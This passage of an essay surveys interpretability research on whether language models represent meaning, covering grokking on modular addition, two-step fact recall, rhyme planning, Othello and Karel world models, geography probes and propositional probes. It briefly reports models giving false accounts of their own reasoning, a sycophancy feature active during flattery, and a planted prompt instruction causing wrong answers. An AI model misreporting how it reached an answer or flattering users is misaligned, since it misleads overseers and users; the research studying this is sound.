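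*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) strengthens the sceptic's case. Li and Webb trained small networks to find which token belonged with another in sequences of arbitrary tokens. The networks developed binding IDs, and swapping them reversed the answer every time. This happened even in a network without attention. The binding IDs were weaker when the network saw only a few different tokens, or when each token always played the same part. The tokens weren't about anything, so a network can bind, point and fetch without any content about the world.

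As the sceptic says, a pointer can't supply content that its target lacks. In most of these experiments, though, the pointer couldn't have led to a real thing, because Ann and Bob are invented. A person who reads the prompt isn't led to a real Ann or Bob either. A fairer example would be a prompt in which Ann is visiting the Eiffel Tower and Bob is visiting the Louvre. If the model's state at "Louvre" is about the museum, a pointer to that state can lead to the museum, just as "the latter" can lead to a person through a name. Otherwise, adding more pointers won't help. Copying states between prompts can't show whether the state is about the museum, since it only replaces one internal state with another.

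## Can a model work out answers it has not stored?

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans described a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences such as "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". One speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Another might have learned the ten names, the ten predicates and a rule for combining them. Both understand all 100 sentences, so we can't tell them apart by testing them on the sentences.

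Evans's solution was to look at how speakers gain and lose the ability to understand sentences. If the speaker with 20 entries forgets what "bald" means, they can no longer understand any of the ten sentences that use it. If the same speaker learns an eleventh name, they can understand ten new sentences without further teaching. The speaker with the list can forget one sentence about baldness and still understand the other nine.

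This test can give the wrong result, as shown by a counterexample from the philosopher Martin Davies, retold in the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020). Suppose a speaker keeps the list of 100 sentences in a grid of memory cells that need two nutrients, one flowing along the rows and the other along the columns. When the supply to a row fails, the speaker forgets ten sentences that share a word, despite having only a list. Davies therefore added a test of revision. If the speaker learns that "bald" means something else, the correction should spread to all ten sentences that contain it. According to the post, this may not be enough, since someone might invent a similar counterexample about revision.

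Davies later applied the idea to neural networks, and Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) extends it to language models. The main condition is causal systematicity, meaning that one component of the network is responsible for all the answers that share a pattern. If a network is systematic about the Eiffel Tower, the same component produces "Paris" for every prompt about the tower's location, and changing that component changes all those answers. If the network has memorised each prompt separately, a change affects the answer to only one prompt.

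Davies also required that similar inputs share some property that engages the common component. He thought that neural networks fail this requirement because the activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar inputs need only lie close together in the network's vector space. A transformer looks up the same embedding for "coffee" in both phrases, so a shared word meets even Davies's stricter requirement at that stage. Paraphrases that share no words have no embeddings in common, so later layers have to bring their representations together.

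Budding's evidence, which she calls preliminary, is the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and carried over to most paraphrases. Even if the edit had carried over to every paraphrase, it would show only that the model uses one stored link for many wordings. Evans's speaker with 20 entries can also understand a sentence nobody has said before. To test whether a network can do this, researchers need a task where they know every possible question and which ones were left out of training.

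### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is such a task. The numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, nine plus five is two. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on about 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums with a modulus of 113. They gave the networks no rule, only pairs of numbers with the right answers.

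The network learned to turn numbers into rotations. It represents a number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $\omega_k a$, where $\omega_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once. To add $a$ and $b$, the network combines their coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos\omega_k(a+b) = \cos\omega_k a\,\cos\omega_k b - \sin\omega_k a\,\sin\omega_k b$$

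$$\sin\omega_k(a+b) = \sin\omega_k a\,\cos\omega_k b + \cos\omega_k a\,\sin\omega_k b$$

Take 55 + 71, an example from Beckmann and Queloz. The ordinary sum is 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. At frequency 1, 55 becomes an angle of 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. The first identity gives

$$(-0.997)(-0.692) - (0.083)(-0.722) \approx 0.750$$

which is the cosine of 41.4°, the angle for 13. The two rotations add up to 401.4°, but a full turn of 360° changes neither sine nor cosine. The network therefore never has to subtract 113.

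It still has to pick out the answer. For each candidate $c$ from 0 to 112, the last step computes a score of $\cos\omega_k(a+b-c)$, which is 1 when $c$ is correct. At frequency 1, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well. At a higher frequency they do worse, but numbers further away come close to 1. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies, five in the case that Beckmann and Queloz describe. Two are enough to show the effect:

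| Candidate | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

### From memorising to generalising

Early in training, the network's accuracy reached 100% on the training sums, but it failed on sums it had not seen. Its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

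To find out what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues removed the trigonometric circuit at different points in training to see how well the network did with memorised sums alone. They also removed everything else to see what the circuit could do by itself. The circuit grew gradually while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, when the training procedure, which penalises large weights, removed the memorised sums. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes training on this task as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises.

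A network can contain much of a method before it can answer correctly. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which some networks trained on sums with many wrong answers mixed in got only 0.40% right. Their weights nevertheless contained waves whose phases (the points where each wave starts) added up in the way the algorithm requires. Idealised networks that the researchers built from these phases got 95.8% right. That success was partly due to the researchers, who knew which algorithm to complete.

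Networks that learn the task also differ from one another. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), some simple networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, transformers use far fewer, and changing the training settings can produce a different circuit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns. Researchers are still working out why training produces waves, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) looks for the reason in the statistics of the training sums.

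Even so, the network does more than retrieve stored text on this task. Most of its correct answers were absent from the training data, and the researchers can explain how it produces them.

### How large models add

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, and researchers disagree about how they do it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights and found that the models place numbers on a helix. The helix combines circles of several periods, such as 10 and 100, with a straight line that represents size. They argue that the models add by rotating, much like the small networks.

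Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe language models as doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which each of many neurons follows a simple rule. One rule might make all answers between 150 and 180 more likely, and another all even answers. On this account, no single neuron computes the sum, but the right answer is the one that most of the active rules make more likely.

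In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and puts it near 92. The other handles the last digits, where a feature that responds to a 6 plus a 9 leads to an answer ending in 5. The model outputs 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. The trace shows no such step, so the explanation probably came from texts about arithmetic.

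These accounts overlap. Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10. A neuron that favours every answer ending in 5 could implement a separate rule or form part of a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Beckmann and Queloz cite all of this work as evidence that real models combine several moduli.

The accounts conflict over how a model combines the two numbers. A rotation multiplies sines and cosines in the same way for every pair, while the last-digit path in Claude seems to respond to particular pairs of digits, like entries in a memorised addition table. Differences between models can't fully explain the conflict, because the helix and heuristics studies both included GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the models get from the two separate helices to the helix for the sum, which is the step in dispute. An intervention could help distinguish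 the two accounts. If a model uses a table, disabling the entry for 6 and 9 should cause errors in 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 but not in 37 + 59, whereas damaging a rotation should affect sums of all kinds.

Even with the table, addition would not be mere retrieval, because its 100 digit pairs and a rough estimate of the sum's size are enough to work out all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Evans's speaker similarly covers 100 sentences with 20 entries.

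### From Dallas to Austin

The same question arises for facts. A model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have learned a direct association between the two cities, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced this prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The word "capital" activated features that favour the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital features raised the score of "Austin". The trace also showed a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

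The researchers then changed the middle step by replacing the features for Texas with features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model now answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. With features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta". A stored phrase that linked Dallas with Austin would not have produced these answers. The second step apparently supplies the capital of whichever state it receives.

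The researchers drew the diagram from a substitute network, which has more readable parts than the model but imitates it imperfectly. They made the swaps in the model itself. They report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment therefore shows that a large model can take two steps internally, but not how often it does.

### How often do two steps work?

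In tests on many questions, models combine facts they know with mixed success. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* that when GPT-3 models knew both facts a question required, they still failed to combine them about 40% of the time. Larger models did no better on this measure. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) removed questions that a model could answer through a shortcut, such as a frequent association between the first and last items. The best models then combined the two facts in about 80% of cases when the middle step was a country, but in about 5% when it was a year.

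A model can retrieve the right middle step and still fail to use it in its higher layers, as happened in several experiments cited in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). One likely reason is that the layers run in a fixed order. If the model retrieves "Texas" only in a late layer, the layers that store the capital of Texas may already have run. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hopping Too Late* by copying a late state back into an earlier layer and letting the model continue from there. In some models, more than half of the wrong answers could be corrected this way.

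The newest test removes recall from the problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) supplies all the facts in seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of these people, and the last asks for one of the linked birth years. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and other designs did no better than guessing. If a transformer worked out the answer in a share $s$ of cases and guessed in the rest, then

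$$s + \frac{1-s}{3} = 0.5$$

so $s$ is only a quarter. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of even this advantage.

These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the result is little evidence of the best that language models can do. It does suggest that two-step inference doesn't come automatically with fluent text. The tests also concern what happens inside the network before it produces a token. A model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" has written down the middle step, and can then answer by recalling one more fact.

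### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model produces one token at a time, but its computations can take later words into account. The same Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse that ended in "grab it", and the model continued with a line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though that doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

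The middle of the line changed to suit the new ending. If the model had selected a rhyme only at the last word, an intervention before the line began should not have changed the earlier words. In this case, the model had selected an ending before it produced the words leading to it.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for a more general pattern. They compressed a model's internal states into short codes and measured how much information the codes from before the output shared with those for later tokens. On tasks that require looking further ahead, such as finding a path, the early states carried information about tokens well beyond the next one. When grammar alone determined the next token, most of the information was about that token. The states also preserved information about correct continuations that the model did not produce.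 Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn that shared information is not a direct measure of planning, since an early state can predict a later word without helping to cause it. The poem experiment gives stronger evidence that early states help cause later words, but it covers far less text.

### Three tiers in one model

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to organise these findings. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds. In conceptual understanding, one feature connects the many descriptions of a thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. In state-of-the-world understanding, links between features reflect facts, and the model can update its representation of the world when things change. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that connects many facts, so the model doesn't need to memorise them. Their main example of principled understanding is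 the network that adds by rotation.

In their view, a model that reaches a higher tier still uses the simpler methods from the tiers below. It ends up with a "motley mix" of memorised text, rough rules and general circuits, all running in parallel. They compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. The Dallas trace fits this description, since a shortcut and a two-step inference both contributed to "Austin".

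An experiment by Merullo and colleagues partly separated recall from reasoning. They removed the weights that matter only for a few inputs and left those that matter a little for many. The model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given.

A model's correct answers are hard to interpret when different mechanisms contribute to them. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible, and these can outweigh it. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, for instance that all vegetations are institutions. A user who tests the model only on sensible premises could not tell which mechanism produced the correct answers.

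Some critics, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, say that models only apply program templates they learned in training. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models have more trouble discovering a new principle on the spot, and say the addition circuit has "crystallized" understanding. That seems a fair description of how general the circuit is. It is less clear whether the circuit understands anything about numbers, because all the evidence concerns how the network gets from one token to another.

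### What is the sum about?

The philosopher Crispin Wright raises a similar objection to Evans's test. Suppose a speaker loses ten sentences that share a word, all at once, and later relearns them all at once. This shows that something inside the speaker corresponds to the shared word, but it might respond to the word's form rather than its meaning. A calculator also passes this kind of test. If the part that handles the digit 7 breaks, every sum containing a 7 fails, even if the marks on the keys are meaningless.

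In modular addition, the network's weights and answers don't determine which number each token stands for. Suppose each token stands for twice its usual number, counting round the circle of 113. Then "55" stands for 110, "71" for 29 and "13" for 26. The sum "55 + 71 = 13" is still correct, because 110 + 29 is 139, which is 26 after one full turn. The same works for every other sum, and for multiplying by any number from 1 to 112, so all 112 readings fit the same weights and answers. People read "55" as fifty-five because the researchers wrote the training sums that way.

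A large language model differs from a model trained only on sums because its training text also uses numerals in other ways. Doubling every number would keep sums on the circle correct, but the phrase "five reasons" would no longer match a list of five.

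## Do internal states track situations or only words?

If a writer promises five reasons, the list that follows usually has five items. A model that predicts such a list could be tracking how many reasons are left, or it could have learned which words tend to follow which. Ordinary text makes it hard to tell which, because writers state most of the relevant facts. So researchers have looked for cases where the next word depends on a situation that the text never describes.

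### A board that the transcript never shows

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs, not the colour changes, even though those changes determine which moves are legal next.

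Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on transcripts of 20 million random legal games of Othello. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and nobody gave it the rules or told it which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The researchers then trained another network without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

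Next they trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. At the trained network's best layer, a probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained network, so the first probe hadn't simply learned to work out the board from any encoding of the moves.

To test whether the network uses this information, they altered its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions from legal play, the average number of mistakes was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is especially hard to explain by word sequences alone, because no transcript leads to those positions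 and so the network can't have learned from one which moves follow them.

Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, had error rates above 20% when the labels were "black" and "white". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that with the labels "mine" and "yours", a linear probe can read the board, and edits along linear directions change the predicted moves. These labels suit the task because a rule for legal moves in terms of "mine" and "yours" is the same on every turn, while a rule in terms of black and white needs two versions. The state for a disc therefore works a bit like the word "today", since "mine" refers to black on one turn and white on the next.

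The choice of labels also affects what one can conclude from a probe's score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately one can predict the board without working out any colour changes. With the labels "black" and "white", a classifier given only which player placed each disc gets 80% of the squares right. The linear probe gets 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks the changes. With "mine" and "yours", the classifier gets 81% and the linear probe 99%.

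Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. All seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy on a test without labelled examples, and they learned very similar features. So in a small world with exact rules, a network that learns only from text can track a situation the text does not describe.

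### Same program, different meanings

After every move in Othello, there is a correct answer about the state of the board. Ordinary language has nothing comparable, but programming languages do. Computer scientists can define a program's meaning exactly, as the series of states it passes through from each possible starting point. This standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a model's output. The idea that a meaning is a procedure had problems when applied to moon rocks, but it suits an instruction like "move", which means whatever it makes the machine do.

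*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) trained a model with 350 million weights on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Five pairs of grids came before each program in the training text. Each pair showed the robot's surroundings before and after the program ran, but never the states in between. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

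As the model wrote each instruction, probes used its activations to predict which way the robot would now be facing, how far it would be from its starting point, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The best probe averaged 82.3% accuracy. But the activations might contain only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's state from that list.

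Jin and Rinard's solution was to change what the instructions mean while leaving the text and the model alone. In one version, they swapped left and right. In the other, they scrambled the meanings, so that "turnRight" moves the robot forward, for instance, and "move" turns it left. Here is what a short program does to a robot that starts out facing north:

| Instruction | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | Meanings scrambled |
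|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | at the start, facing east | at the start, facing west | 1 north, facing north |
| move | 1 east, facing east | 1 west, facing west | 1 north, facing west |
| move | 2 east, facing east | 2 west, facing west | 1 north, facing south |
| turnLeft | 2 east, facing north | 2 west, facing north | 1 north, facing west |

They then trained new probes to read the new states from the old activations. If the activations were only a list of instructions, a probe should learn any of the three sets of meanings about equally well. If they already contained the robot's real position, the other two sets should be harder to learn.

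The other two were harder for the probes to extract, but not always by much. The linear probe scored 63.2% with the original meanings, 57.3% with left and right swapped, and 53.1% with scrambled meanings. The most powerful probe scored 82.3%, 80.6% and 76.1%. We would expect a small drop for the swap, since the robot's new path is mostly a mirror image of the old one, and a probe that can extract "2 east" can easily output "2 west". Scrambling is the better test. The most powerful probe still scored 76.1% on meanings that the model had no reason to learn, so most of its original score may have come from the probe itself. Only the difference of about six points is clear evidence about the model. Jin and Rinard therefore conclude only that the probe can't account for a statistically significant part of the score.

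Two other results support them. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose together with the share of correct programs. Every program in the training text had at least six instructions, so the model couldn't have retrieved the states for shorter programs.

Unlike the Othello study, this one didn't change the model's states to see how its output would change. Rinard acknowledged in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* that the results are consistent with the model using its internal representation of the grid, but that the experiments weren't designed to test this.

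The finding may also not extend to real software. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed four code models for the final value of a variable in ordinary Python programs. Picking at random from the values visible in the prompt gives the right answer about 31% of the time, and the probes were right only 0.9 to 1.2 times as often. The models themselves were right 70% to 75% of the time. They may compute the value only when it is needed, or hold it in a form that the probes can't decode.

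### A map inside Llama-2?

Places and dates are a harder case, because many texts mention them. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the open Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea. They trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions account for. With the largest model, at 70 billion weights, the probe reached 0.91 on places it hadn't seen in training. A probe for the years in which historical figures died reached 0.84.

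They also found some evidence that models use their internal representations of dates. They had a smaller model complete phrases that ended in "was written in 19" while they fixed a single neuron at different values. This changed the decade that the model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a probe could score well even if the model recorded only which country a place is in, because the probe itself could learn where each country lies. So they trained probes with one country left out at a time. They measured error as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. This error was about 16% for places in a left-out country, compared with 7% when the probe had seen the country and 50% for random predictions. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction from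 the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned the geography.

Part of the score could come from the spelling of the names. Garg predicted the coordinates from runs of two to four letters and reached an $R^2$ of 0.61, which is less surprising when one considers how few places in Brazil end in "-grad". A fairer measure of a probe is how much of the remaining gap it closes:

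$$\frac{0.91 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.77$$

The largest model's activations provide a lot of information beyond the spelling of place names. But for places within New York City, spelling alone scores 0.33 and the largest model scores 0.36, so the published score is not evidence that the model has a map of the city.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, compared Llama-2 with static word vectors. These record which words tend to appear near each other, and each word has the same vector in every sentence. The average of the vectors for the words in a place's name predicts the place's coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. Some of the clues are indirect, such as eastern places having vectors closer to British spellings like "learnt" and "organising". Using a separate vector for each Wikipedia article removes any doubt about which place a name refers to and raises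 $R^2$ to 0.79. Llama-2-7B reached about 0.89 on the same places, with a median error of about 760 km instead of 2,450 km.

Most of the model's advantage comes from putting places in the right country. A rule that answers with the average coordinates of a place's true country reaches 0.96, better than any of the models. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predictions correlated only weakly with the real positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But when Barenholtz removed the information about countries from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The model seems to contain some information about where places are within their countries, but that information is imprecise.

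*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps explain why these vectors look like maps. It proves that, for simple word vectors, patterns of word co-occurrence are enough to arrange times of the year in a circle and places on a curved sheet. Larger models show the same shapes. A map-like arrangement therefore doesn't prove that a model goes beyond word associations. This explanation also doesn't count against the claim that the states are about places, because closeness is often why people mention two places together.

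### One feature for many kinds of input

A state that tracks only words should depend on particular words. The Golden Gate Bridge feature doesn't, since it responds to several languages and to pictures. Beckmann and Queloz describe an "eye" feature with a wider range. It responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the face ":)", and to lines of code that draw eyes. Most colons have nothing to do with eyes, so the feature must be responding to what the colon depicts in the face.

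Models also share components between programming languages. Java code can introduce a whole number as "int x", while Go puts the type last, as in "var x int". In each of three models, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (*Beyond Syntax*) found attention heads that carry a variable's type to its name in Python, Java and Go alike. A probe trained on one language could identify the types in another with 72% to 100% accuracy. Disabling these heads reduced that accuracy to between 20% and 75%. Even then, most of the probes for Java and Go still worked well in their own language, so the models seem to hold the type in a language-specific form too. North and colleagues measured the effect on probes, not on the code the models produce.

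This evidence makes it unlikely that the states track strings. But an "eye" feature responds to a kind of thing, and a situation also includes relations between things, such as a robot being two spaces east of where it started, so a model could have thousands of shared features and still fail to represent who did what.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models internally distinguish between events that are common, less common, impossible and nonsensical. Examples of the four are chilling a drink with ice, with snow, with fire and with yesterday. The sentences in the main dataset are about equally rare in ordinary text, so counting how often people write them wouldn't help much in telling the four kinds apart.

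For each pair of kinds, the researchers recorded a model's activations at the full stop of matched sentences and averaged the differences:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $r_i^{+}$ might come from a sentence about baking a cake in an oven, and $r_i^{-}$ from one about baking a cake in a freezer. To classify two new sentences, the researchers checked which one's activations pointed further in the direction of $\bar{v}$. In models with at least 2 billion weights, this worked at least as well as comparing the probabilities the model gives the two sentences, and often much better. Smaller models did worse.

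The directions also worked on other datasets, whose sentences are impossible or nonsensical for different reasons. One dataset includes pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so their static word vectors have the same average. Telling them apart therefore takes more than the word associations that predict where places are, but it doesn't require a full representation of the event. "Laptop" rarely appears as the subject of "bought", and Lepori and colleagues suggest that models may recognize nonsense from such patterns. During training, the models learned to separate nonsense from other events first and improbable events from impossible ones last.

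The researchers then used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. For Gemma-2-9B, some of the results were:

| Someone is about to ... | People who said "possible" | Prediction from internal states | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
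| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The last two rows are the most interesting because their sentences differ in a single ordinary word. The drop in the prediction from 67% to 25% is hard to explain unless the states reflect something about how long people can stay awake. Another explanation could be that texts about sleeplessness mention days far more often than years, and the study doesn't rule that out. The evidence that the models use these directions is still preliminary.

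### Accurate routes, impossible streets

A network can predict well and still lack a coherent model of the situation. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and co-authors recovered the street maps implied by transformers that had learned to find routes through New York. According to MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, the maps had hundreds of extra streets crossing the real grid, some with impossible orientations or running above other streets.

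This result has two possible interpretations. The network may have an inaccurate map of Manhattan, much as a tourist who draws the city with impossible streets has still drawn a map of it. That would support the claim that the network's internal states have content, because they could be wrong about the streets. But the network may instead have many separate rules of thumb, each good enough for some routes. In that case it has no map that could be wrong, and the drawing shows what happens when researchers combine the rules into one map.

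A second test is whether what a network learns from one task helps it with new ones. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to the difference between Kepler and Newton. He says both had models that worked very well on one task, but Newton's ideas also generalised to new ones. Similarly, a network might predict a planet's path perfectly but have no state that corresponds to gravity. One could test the Othello network this way by retraining it on a few examples to name the player with more discs. If its board state is a general record of the game, it should learn this faster than a network trained from scratch.

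Language models also encode relations between words unevenly. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to sort word pairs into synonyms, opposites, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' average accuracy across layers was 91% for opposites and 72% for synonyms. It was 80% for pairs like "dog" and "beagle", where the second word is more specific, but 66% for pairs like "dog" and "animal", where it is more general. These are the same relation in opposite directions, so we would expect similar scores if the model had a single, orderly hierarchy of kinds. Accuracy was lower on all four relations in the study's two smaller models. A low score may partly reflect a weak probe, and Diera and Scherp didn't test whether the models' own answers are equally uneven.

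### What does the Othello state represent?

Of all these cases, the Othello network comes closest to meeting Harding's criteria. Its states carry information about the board, and changing them changes the predicted moves to fit the new board. Researchers still need to find an error that the network makes by itself. The version trained on championship games would supply plenty of cases to check, since about 5% of its top predictions were illegal. Researchers could decode the board from the network's states just before an illegal move and check whether the move would be legal on that board. If so, and if correcting the wrong square also corrected the prediction, they would have good reason to say that the network had misrepresented the position.

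But the state would still have to be about something. A program generated the 20 million random games, so no one ever put those discs on a board. The state could at most be about an abstract position, as when a player thinks about a position nobody has reached. Even then, the transcripts don't determine which position it is about. If we reflect the board along a diagonal, so that C5 becomes E3 and D6 becomes F4, every legal game remains legal. The network's predictions therefore fit the reflected board as well as the original, and whether either is the right one depends on whether structural similarity can determine content at all. By contrast, people wrote many of Llama-2's training texts about real places, some of which they had seen, so something could at least connect the model's state for Paris with the city.

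## Do models hold whole claims, and can these be read out?

A model's internal state can be about Paris without making a claim about Paris. If features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for "red" are active together, the model might be processing "The bridge is red", "The bridge isn't red" or "A red car is crossing the bridge". In an example from Chalmers, the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, and the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

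Representing a claim is also different from believing it. A model may represent the bridge as blue because a story describes it that way, because a user wants to repaint it, or because the model is mistaken. Philosophers call belief, desire, supposition and similar states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers uses the term propositional interpretability for explaining AI systems in terms of these attitudes. He distinguishes active judgments, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would hold in its weights. A sleeping person, for example, still has the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France.

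### A log of attitudes

Chalmers challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would list a model's attitudes as they change. His sample log for a chess player contains the goal of winning, a judgment with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would add the reasons for each entry and the mechanisms behind it.

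The log might never end, because anyone who believes that the bridge is red arguably also believes that it is red or made of cheese, and so on for every alternative. Chalmers suggests listing only active or especially significant attitudes. A harder problem is that nobody has a complete theory for deriving a network's attitudes from facts about its computation. If the content of an attitude depends partly on a system's surroundings, as many philosophers think, writing the log also requires facts from outside the network.

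Existing tools each supply only part of a log. To train a probe, researchers have to choose in advance which claims it should look for and know which of those claims are true. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody specified, but these mostly represent concepts rather than whole claims. Chalmers doubts that even the concepts are always labeled correctly. For example, a "sycophancy" feature is active when Claude flatters someone, but one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. It's also unclear how to extend these methods from beliefs to goals. A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, but it is often a false account of how the model reached its answer.

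Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds by allowing the log to contain "generalized" attitudes. Even a thermostat can have these: it can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. This makes the project easier to start, but a sceptic can accept every entry in such a log and still hold that its content is derived from the people who built the thermostat.

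### Reading claims from a short text

The most direct attempt to read whole claims builds on the finding that models bind entities to their attributes. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt used one probe to find names and others to find attributes such as countries and jobs. They then checked which names and attributes the model had bound together. From a text in which Greg lives in Italy, the method can produce the claim LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Because the same probes can be combined to form different claims, the researchers don't need a separate probe for each claim, but they must choose the kinds of attribute in advance.

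They trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. In some tests, an instruction planted in the prompt led the model to answer incorrectly, but the decoded claims still matched the text, so the model was apparently representing something different from what it output. The decoded claims were about what the text said about Greg, though, and a model could represent those claims without representing them as true.

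### The search for a truth direction

If a model internally marked the claims it accepts as true, researchers could use that mark to identify them. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell looked for such a mark by training classifiers to tell true sentences from false ones using a model's activations (*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, 2023). The classifiers averaged 71% to 83% accuracy on test sentences, depending on the language model.

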